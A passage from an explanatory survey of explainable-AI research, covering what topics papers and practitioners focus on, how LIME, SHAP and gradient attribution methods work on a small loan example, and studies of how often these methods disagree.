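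To check the answers, they answered 25 random pairs of a paper and a question by hand, and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The check also covered little more than one case per question, so it can't show which questions the model handled badly. This matters most for rare topics, where even a few false positives could make up much of the total.

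By this count, 31% of the papers were about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into simpler parts. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19%, feature attribution for 18%, and data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples, for only 2%. The topics overlap, since many researchers use sparse autoencoders for mechanistic work. The share of mechanistic papers was higher in the later year at all three conferences, and at ICLR it rose from 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

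Authors described about half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post hoc explanations of black boxes. These proportions don't fit well with the common view that XAI means post hoc explanation. The model's classifications relied on these unverified descriptions, however, and some authors may call a network interpretable when people can follow only part of it.

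Most of the papers (77%) proposed a new method as their main contribution, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. Faithfulness was the usual test, and 56% claimed to check it in experiments, while 11% included a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers have been building methods before deciding what the methods are for.

The 77% alone is weak evidence for this, because new methods are probably common in other topics at the same conferences too, and there is no comparison with them. The shortage of definitions is stronger evidence, because two papers that never state their objective precisely can both report success, and a reader has no good way to decide between them. User studies are scarce in the sample partly because the researchers left out venues for human-computer interaction, where they note such studies are more common. When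 they repeated the exercise on 79 papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and 108 from ACL, a conference on language technology, the share with user studies was close to 20% at both.

### What people use

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people with experience of explaining models and asked them about a recent project. Nine had used only interpretable models, so the main results cover the other 34. The methods they chose look very different from those in the conference papers.

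| Topic | Papers mainly about it (of 617) | People who used or studied it (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-based explanation | 31% | 29.4% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 11.8% |
| Feature attribution | 18% | 70.6% |
| Data attribution | 2% | 8.8% |

Feature attribution's lead is too large to be an accident of sampling, even though each person accounts for almost three percentage points. Including the nine users of interpretable models would lower its share to 55.8%, which would still be the highest. But the 34 participants are not typical of industry, since about 71% worked in universities and 18% in companies. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to take part.

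Convenience seems to explain much of the pattern. Respondents most often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%), while 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. The 24 users of feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Nearly a quarter of all 34 respondents had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Still, about three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. That may well be true, but these respondents often had no way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

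### Why the maps differ

Much of the disagreement between these maps follows from how the researchers selected their material.

| Map | Material | Selection | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi | 5,199 papers | At least two keywords, plus reading lists and citations | To 2022 |
| Cunningham and Greene | 20,604 papers | Jacovi's papers and others linked to them | 1889–2023 |
| Aria and colleagues | 3,628 journal articles | One of three phrases in the title | 2017–2025 |
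| Moshkovitz and colleagues, papers | 617 conference papers | One of four words in the abstract, then a check by a language model | 2023–2024, plus ICLR 2025 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, survey | 34 people | Experience with explanation methods | A recent project |

An ICLR 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders with "interpretable" in its abstract would probably be among the 617. It would be too recent for Jacovi, and it would not be in the Scopus collection, which contains only journal articles with an XAI phrase in the title. A 2024 journal article called "Explainable AI for landslide prediction" would be only in the Scopus collection. Someone who read only the conference papers could think that XAI was mostly about the insides of neural networks, while someone who read only the journal articles could think it was a set of tools for medicine, engineering and environmental science.

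The share of papers on each topic varies by venue, even when the method of counting stays the same. Using the same questions for both conferences, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that mechanistic interpretability accounted for 27% of the explainability papers at ACL and 8% at CVPR, while feature attribution accounted for 9% at ACL and 23% at CVPR.

The gap between 18% and 70.6% is probably due in part to the model classifying each paper by its main subject, whereas people in the survey could tick every method they had used. Researchers also publish on problems that are still open, while users tend to pick tools that already exist. A count of recent papers will therefore understate the importance of established tools such as LIME and SHAP, and a count of users will understate the importance of ideas that nobody has yet turned into convenient software.

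## LIME and SHAP, which score the inputs behind one prediction

Feature attribution was by far the most popular approach in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, and LIME and SHAP are its two best-known methods. Both need only a model's inputs and outputs, yet they score our refused applicant's inputs quite differently. The scores differ because the methods measure different things about the same refusal, not because either one miscalculates.

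### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be nearly linear around one input, so that a short list of weights can describe it there. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Describe the input in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture.
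2. Make many altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Choose a few features and fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, so that errors on close copies count most. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

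L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box and πₓ is the closeness weight. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. In the linear version,

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its description as a list of present and absent parts, and D is a distance. The width σ decides how quickly the weights fall as copies become less like the original. Ω simply rules out explanations with more than K features. The software first picks K features using Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights.

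Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of present and absent patches can't reveal the reason, because the colour is in every patch. And if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, no linear explanation will be faithful. They suggested measuring how well the explanation matches the model on the altered copies and showing users the result. They also tested LIME on models trained to use at most ten features for any prediction, and it recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is a good result, but the test required models simple enough that the right answer was known.

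### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known LIME experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two wrong ones were for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that had counted towards each prediction.

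| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since snow is hard to overlook once someone has highlighted it. But the same students answered the same questions twice, and no group took a second look without explanations. The classifier also had one gross fault that anyone could recognise in a picture, whereas a loan officer looking at scores for income and savings has no such obvious sign that something is wrong.

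Another of their experiments, closer to ordinary practice, used a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts from the same collection, partly because it relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", but 57.3% accurate on a new set of web pages. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) and better on the web pages (69.0%). People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, could usually pick the better classifier from explanations of a few predictions, although the other one scored higher on the standard test, accuracy on held-out posts.

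### How SHAP works

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members according to what each adds. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

To apply Shapley's method, one needs to know what every subset of the features would "earn" without the rest. Lundberg and Lee defined this value function as the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the subset S:

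v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

When we know nothing about our applicant, v is 3/8, the share of all applicants whom the model approves. If we know only that she has savings, v is 1/2, because half of the applicants with savings also have a steady income. If we know only that she has no guarantor, v is 1/4. If we know she has no steady income, v is 0, whatever else we know.

The Shapley value of feature i averages what i adds to each subset of the other features. With M features in total,

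φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every subset S that leaves out i. The factorials look forbidding, but they only count orderings. One can get the same result by revealing the features one at a time in every possible order, noting how much v changes at each step, and averaging. Three features have six orders:

| Order of revealing | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
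|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, guarantor | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, guarantor, savings | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings, income, guarantor | −0.5 | +0.125 | 0 |
| Savings, guarantor, income | −0.5 | +0.125 | 0 |
| Guarantor, income, savings | −0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Guarantor, savings, income | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **−0.417** | **+0.083** | **−0.042** |

The three averages sum to −0.375, the difference between her output of 0 and the starting point of 0.375. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score must not fall. They proved that, among explanations that add up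 one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties once the value function is fixed.

Lundberg and Lee also found that a regression much like LIME's will produce Shapley values if the weights change. A copy that keeps k of the M features must get the weight

(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy that keeps one or nine of them, and about 0.0014 to a copy that keeps five. LIME's weights, which favour copies close to the original, are a rule of thumb and do not give Shapley values, so its scores can violate local accuracy or consistency.

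### What the two sets of scores mean

To apply LIME to the loan, suppose the bank submits all eight possible forms and weights them equally. Because the eight forms are perfectly balanced, each coefficient is just the average output for "yes" minus the average output for "no":

- Income: 3/4 − 0 = 0.75
- Savings: 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25
- Guarantor: 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25

In a smaller neighbourhood, only her own form and the three forms that differ from it by one answer count. Changing income to "yes" turns the refusal into an approval, but removing her savings or adding a guarantor does not. The coefficients therefore become 1 for income, 0 for savings and 0 for a guarantor.

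| Method | Income | Savings | Guarantor | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.417 | +0.083 | −0.042 | How did her answers move the output from the average of 0.375 down to 0? |
| LIME, all forms equal | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Across all applicants, how much does each "yes" raise the output on average? |
| LIME, single changes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Which one change to her form would alter the decision? |

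The signs conflict less than they seem to, because LIME's coefficients here describe how having an income would affect the prediction, while SHAP scores the effect of her having none.

The other differences are real. With equal weights, LIME gives all eight applicants the same coefficients, so the result is a global surrogate and isn't specific to her. The narrow version is the most useful for someone who wants a loan. A bank could truthfully call either version "the LIME explanation", and they differ technically only in the width σ.

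SHAP's small negative score for the guarantor could easily mislead her into looking for one, although the model would still refuse her. The score comes entirely from the two orders that reveal the guarantor first, before her income is known. It correctly describes how information changes the expected output, but it is a poor guide to what she should do.

### Gradient methods

Gradients are a faster way to score a neural network's inputs if one has access to the model's internals. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed how strongly an image classifier's score for one class responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and displayed the sizes of these responses as a "saliency map". This takes a single backward pass through the network, whereas LIME may need to run the model thousands of times. In effect, the method replaces the network with its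 best linear approximation at a single input.

An applicant either has a guarantor or doesn't, but the lending formula I × (S + G − S × G) also accepts fractions. At our applicant's position, its gradients are 1 for income and 0 for the other inputs, which matches LIME's scores when it changes one input at a time. A neural network that gave the same answers in all eight yes-or-no cases could have quite different gradients, because those answers don't determine its outputs for the fractions in between.

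Plain gradients fail when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that it has entirely produced. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

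IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so x gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters a lot. If the bank compares our applicant with someone who answers "no" to everything, all her scores are zero, because the model rejects both applicants and there is no difference to divide. If it compares her with an applicant who has savings and a steady income, income gets −1 and the other features get 0.

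*SmoothGrad*, by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), deals with a different fault, the scattered specks that make many saliency maps hard to read. They showed that a network's gradients can fluctuate sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so they add random noise to the image, compute a map for each noisy copy and average the maps. They found that noise of 10% to 20% worked well and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. But they judged the maps by eye, looking for highlights that fell on the object, and they acknowledged that the specks might accurately reflect what the network was using. Their evidence therefore can't show that the tidier maps are more faithful, although they are certainly more plausible.

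Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when both are calculated exactly. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it remains the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either input alone leaves the output at zero. Each method satisfies a set of reasonable axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

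### Do the axioms fit explanation?

Much of the authority of Shapley values comes from a proof that they are the only scores with certain good properties. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that these properties suit dividing earnings better than explaining a model. They object in particular to additivity, an axiom in the classical proof, which requires that when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games. Without this axiom, Shapley values are no longer the only scores that satisfy the remaining axioms.

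Additivity suits a model that adds up the effects of its inputs. Kumar and her co-authors contrast this with a model that multiplies its inputs. Suppose that two inputs are independent and average zero, and that in one case they are 1 and 10. The output is 10, and SHAP gives each input 5. It would give equal shares whatever the two numbers were. This is defensible as a division of credit, since knowing only one input leaves the expected output at zero. But it is a bad guide to the effect of changing an input. Raising the 1 to 2 would double the output, whereas raising the 10 to 11 would add only a tenth.

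They also question the comparison built into the scores. Tim Miller stressed that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. SHAP explains why the output was f(x) instead of the average output, which may not match any actual case. Our applicant wants to know why she got a 0 instead of a 1. SHAP instead compares her 0 with the average of 0.375, which no one has ever received because the model gives everyone either 0 or 1.

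The scores also do not show whether raising or lowering an input would improve the result. In another of their examples, the model's output for a person is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the population. Someone with x = 1 gets the best possible output, 2, and her x has a SHAP value of +2. She may conclude that a higher x would raise her output, but any change to x would lower it.

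Lundberg and Lee's theorem holds despite these objections. It proves that SHAP's scores are the only ones with the required properties, and the objections dispute the further claim that this makes them the right explanation. Anyone who wants to know how a prediction differs from the average, and who accepts an even-handed division of joint effects, has good reason to use SHAP. The applicant who wants to know what to do next has much less reason to use it.

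### True to the model or true to the data

The longest-running dispute is about how the value function should fill in unknown features. There are two main options. The conditional version, which many papers call "observational", uses the values that usually accompany the known ones. The marginal version, often called "interventional", draws the unknown features from the whole population and ignores what is known. The two agree if the features are independent, as in our loan example, but can differ a great deal if they are not.

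To see the difference, suppose the bank also asks on its form whether the applicant receives a monthly payslip. In this population, only people with a steady income receive one, and all of them do. The model doesn't use the answer. Our applicant has no payslip.

| Version | Income | Payslip | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.417 | 0 | +0.083 | −0.042 |
| Conditional | −0.198 | −0.198 | +0.052 | −0.031 |

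Both rows sum to −0.375. Under the conditional version, her lack of a payslip reveals that she has no steady income, so the payslip is assigned half of the blame for a decision it did not affect. The scores for savings and the guarantor shrink as well, although the model has not changed.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the features were independent, which gives the marginal version. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal version should have been the definition. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, so to find out what one input did, we should set it ourselves and let the others vary as they naturally do, as in an experiment. Changing the payslip answer on a form to "no", for example, would not take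 away anybody's income. The argument assumes only that the program computes its output from what is on the form, so it doesn't require knowing how income and payslips are related in the world.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that uniqueness is no basis for choosing between value functions, because each one has its own "unique" Shapley values. In a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, the conditional version still gave those seven features non-zero scores. They also found that when data has many decimal places and nobody else in the training data shares any of a patient's exact values, all the features get equal scores, because any one value identifies the patient completely.

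Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a "catch-22". The marginal version runs the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as an applicant with a steady income and no payslip. The model was not trained on such applicants, so its output for them may be arbitrary. It may also be deliberately misleading. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but not on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP's software generates, which made the scores look fair. The conditional version avoids impossible combinations, but it requires a model of how all the features depend on one another, and its scores change with the choice of features to include.

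Lundberg and Lee replied with Chen and Janizek in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), where they argue that neither the marginal nor the conditional version is right in general. They recommend the marginal version for learning how a particular model behaves, but say the conditional one, which spreads credit across related features, may be preferable for using a model to learn about the world. They tested both cases.

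For the first, they trained a simple model on data from LendingClub, a lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They changed each applicant's features to the population average, one at a time, in the order given by the scores. Following the marginal scores reduced the predicted risk much faster. This supports their advice, but the result was nearly certain in advance. For a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change they measured. Many applicants also could not make such changes, since age was one of the features.

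For the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional scores found more of the 40 than the marginal scores did. But the marginal scores also improved when the researchers switched to a type of regression that itself shares weight among related genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

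Chen and colleagues see another use for the conditional version. For a model of mortality that left out body mass index, this version still gave the index some importance, because the index is correlated with features the model did use. An auditor could use such scores to check whether a lender's model relies on stand-ins for a characteristic it officially excludes, though ordinary correlations might show the same thing.

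Their reply is convincing about the value function. A refused applicant is complaining about this bank's model, so blaming a payslip that the model did not use would misrepresent the model. But the reply does not address the objections to additivity or to the comparison with an average, which apply to both versions.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work, and notes that SHAP's creators have adopted it for its causal interpretation and that the most common software packages use it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent versions of TreeSHAP, the fast implementation for models built from decision trees, also use it by default.

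Yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version the standard one and looks for better ways to estimate it with models pretrained for tabular data. Because both versions are in use, a loan officer who reads only "SHAP value: −0.2" cannot tell whether the model used the feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper name the version it computes, as Sundararajan and Najmi had already requested.

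*Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of even a zero score depends entirely on the value function, which may concern a model's predictions, its errors or the effects of an intervention. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports a related criticism of scores for a feature's importance across a whole population. The statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman object that Shapley values average so many comparisons that their size matches no tangible quantity, such as the share of variation that a feature explains. The two statisticians have proposed different axioms.

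Other critics want to replace the value function or restrict the models. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes "corrected SHAP scores" based on a logical definition of explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove that even exact marginal scores are uninformative about a decision tree's other predictions unless the tree's complexity is limited.

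## A study of how often explanation methods contradict each other

LIME and SHAP gave different scores for one refused applicant, on a model with only three inputs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how common such conflicts are in practice and what people do about them in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. The researchers interviewed data scientists, compared six methods on four datasets and asked users to choose between conflicting explanations. The study appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, and later papers use the name "disagreement problem".

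### What counts as a disagreement

The 25 interviewees worked for three US companies in technology and finance, and all used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP in their jobs. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree in some way. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainable machine-learning groups and mailing lists, so the interviewees were heavy users, and the percentage is probably lower among data scientists in general.

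Nearly all interviewees (24) thought raw scores were not comparable across methods, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. But they expected the methods to support the same conclusions. Most counted it as a disagreement if two explanations had different top features (21 people), gave those features different signs (19) or put them in a different order (18). Sixteen also compared particular pairs of features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

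Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four compare the k features with the largest scores, ignoring sign, in each explanation:

- Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features that are in the same place in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features that have the same sign.
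- Signed rank agreement requires the same place and the same sign.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of features. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of chosen features that both explanations put in the same order.

Suppose that a bank has a larger model, and two methods give these top-five lists for one refusal:

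| Place | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (−) | Income (−) |
| 2 | Debts (−) | Savings (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Loan size (−) |
| 4 | Savings (+) | Debts (+) |
| 5 | Rent (−) | Years at address (+) |

The lists share income, debts and savings, so feature agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Only income has the same rank, so rank agreement is 0.2. Income and savings have matching signs but debts do not, so sign agreement is 0.4.

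Rank agreement penalises small shifts in position heavily. If method B had put one new feature at the top and moved A's first four down a place, the lists would share four features but score 0. The researchers also tried a softer version, which gives partial credit for close ranks and would score this case 0.64. Sign agreement can also mislead, because it would count the opposite signs that SHAP and LIME gave our applicant's income as a conflict, although the signs differ only because the methods use different conventions.

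### What the comparison found

| Data | Prediction | Models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 4,937 defendants, 7 features | High or low risk score | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, gradient-boosted trees |
| German Credit: 1,000 applicants, 20 features | High or low risk of default | The same four kinds |
| AG News: 127,600 sentences | Topic of the article | A neural network for text |
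| ImageNet: pictures in 1,000 categories | Object shown | A neural network for images |

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The six methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanation scores barely changed, so random noise should not explain most of the conflicts. Tree-based models have no gradients, so the comparison for those models covers only LIME and Kernel SHAP.

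On the COMPAS neural network, the methods agreed somewhat better about which features mattered than about their order or sign. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, meaning that the two orders were closer to opposite than to identical. The scores for feature agreement were better partly because any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. The measure therefore cannot fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71, just under the 0.75 that the researchers used as the threshold for non-trivial disagreement.

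The news sentences had many more features, because each word counts as one. The researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, and rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random orders would score about 0.02, so the methods had something in common, but a person who looked only at the words each method ranked highest would often get different explanations.

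On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first pair scored large patches of each image and the second pair scored individual pixels. Ranking a few patches consistently is much easier than ranking many thousands of pixels, and neighbouring pixels may be nearly interchangeable to a person looking at the map of scores. Krishna and colleagues suggest that how much the methods disagree may depend heavily on how finely they divide an image.

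The methods disagreed about neural networks as much as, or more than, they did about logistic regression. The researchers tentatively attribute this to complex models being harder to approximate, which makes the methods more likely to produce false explanations that differ from one another. But the methods also disagreed about logistic regression, and it is less obvious what they could have got wrong about a linear formula passed through a fixed curve.

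### How people chose between explanations

The user study also had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had already taken part in the interviews, so the two parts involved 38 people in total, although the paper's introduction calls the user study participants "another set" of data scientists. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

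That percentage is a poor guide to how often explanations conflict in daily work, because the researchers selected the examples. The main text says they chose examples with high disagreement, but the appendix says they chose, for each pair, the defendant with the highest rank correlation. These procedures are opposites, and the paper does not resolve the discrepancy.

What people did next is more informative. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and Gradient × Input only 7.0%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". Their reasons fell into three main groups:

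- One method was better in general, for example because its theory was stronger or its paper more recent (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP were the right tools for data in tables (23%).

People who choose between explanations by intuition will favour plausible ones, and this could hide the faults that an explanation should expose. If a model relies on race, a faithful explanation will look wrong to someone who expects the model to rely on previous convictions. One participant, however, noticed that Gradient × Input highlighted only age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data.

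Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered disagreements between explanation methods. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The study's most quoted result, that 86% used ad hoc heuristics or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people. The result is consistent with Moshkovitz and colleagues' later survey, in which convenience and popularity were the most common reasons for choosing a method, but neither sample is large.

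One of the participants who answered "it depends" gave a more thoughtful response, writing that the choice depended on whether one wanted to compare a person with some baseline or to understand the model's behaviour close to that person's data.

### Eight methods, several neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, developed a mathematical version of that answer. Han and Lakkaraju had also worked on the disagreement study. They showed that eight methods, including all six from that study, can be written as solutions to one problem:

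g* = arg min E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here f is the black box, x₀ is the input and ξ is a random change to it. The explanation g* is the simple model with the smallest average error ℓ over the changed inputs. The methods differ in the changes they consider (Han and colleagues call these the neighbourhood) and in whether g has to match the outputs of f or its gradients.

| Method | Changes to the input | What g has to match |
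|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise of a chosen size | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Scaling all features by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | Scaling by a factor very close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Switching off features, with more weight on close copies | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Switching off features, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

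The other two are occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, and C-LIME, a variant of LIME that adds random noise.

Two explanation methods can rank features differently without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose a linear model computes a credit score as 2 × years in the current job + 1 × savings in thousands of dollars, and an applicant has one year in her job and three thousand dollars in savings. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad both return the weights, 2 and 1, so they rank years in the job first. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both return 2 and 3, so they rank savings first. Another year in the job would raise her score more than another thousand dollars would, but her savings contribute more to her current score.

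The COMPAS results fit this account well. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, while pairs that mixed the two groups disagreed. The account fits less well on news text, where plain gradients and Gradient × Input shared 61% of their top words despite belonging to different groups.

Han and colleagues also proved what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. If d is the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of a given type can achieve over all inputs, then however well an explanation of that type fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For example, the narrow LIME explanation of our loan, with coefficients of 1 for income and 0 for everything else, is exactly right for the applicant's own form and the three forms that differ from it by one answer. But it wrongly predicts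 approval for someone with a steady income and neither savings nor a guarantor. Even the best linear explanation is off by at least 1/3 for some of the eight applicants.

The theorem is less surprising than its name suggests, because it follows almost directly from the fact that a straight line cannot match a curve everywhere. It does not show how far two popular methods will differ on a given dataset, or which neighbourhood a bank's applicants care about. Still, it means that more research will not find one linear explanation that suits every purpose.

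To help people choose a method, Han and colleagues propose a test called model recovery. If the black box is a simple model, an explanation method should return that model. For continuous data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass the test, while the others return each weight multiplied by its input. For yes-or-no data such as our loan form, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion, and they found no existing method suitable for features with several discrete values. The test favours one of the two questions in the credit-score example, because someone who wants to know what contributed to a score may want the weight multiplied by the input.

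Attempts to settle disagreements by measurement face the same difficulty. Han and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy, then altered the features that each method had ranked lowest. If a method ranks features well, this should hardly change the prediction. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when those features were replaced with zeros. When random noise was added instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. The two people in the user study who suggested measuring faithfulness would still have had to decide how to measure it. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* makes a similar complaint about the number of measures available.

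Recent papers argue that methods often disagree because they calculate different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises users to check that two methods explain the same output, divide the input in the same way and use the same value function before treating a conflict as evidence of a fault. By this standard, plain gradients and Kernel SHAP can be expected to differ, but a method that gives different rankings on repeated runs with identical settings is unstable. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods fill in missing features and how they treat interactions, then looks for regions of the data where explanations agree. For the loan, one could start by separating applicants with and without a steady income, because everyone without one is refused and the methods therefore have nothing to disagree about in that group.

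A single method can give conflicting results when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, notes that changing the size of the grey square used to cover part of the picture can move the highlighted area in an occlusion map. A user who relies on only one method can therefore have a disagreement problem without knowing it.

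### Agreement as a remedy and as a test

Some researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement rather than explain it. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues trained neural networks with a penalty for low correlation between two explanations, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. A setting called λ controls the penalty's weight relative to accuracy.

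On a housing dataset, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the penalty, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell as λ increased (by less than two percentage points in one example on electricity data), but the networks stayed more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

A network could avoid the penalty by making every explanation equally useless. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, LIME ranked a random feature among its top five in 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with the penalty. The lower rate is reassuring, but an explanation can ignore random noise and still misrepresent how the model uses its real features.

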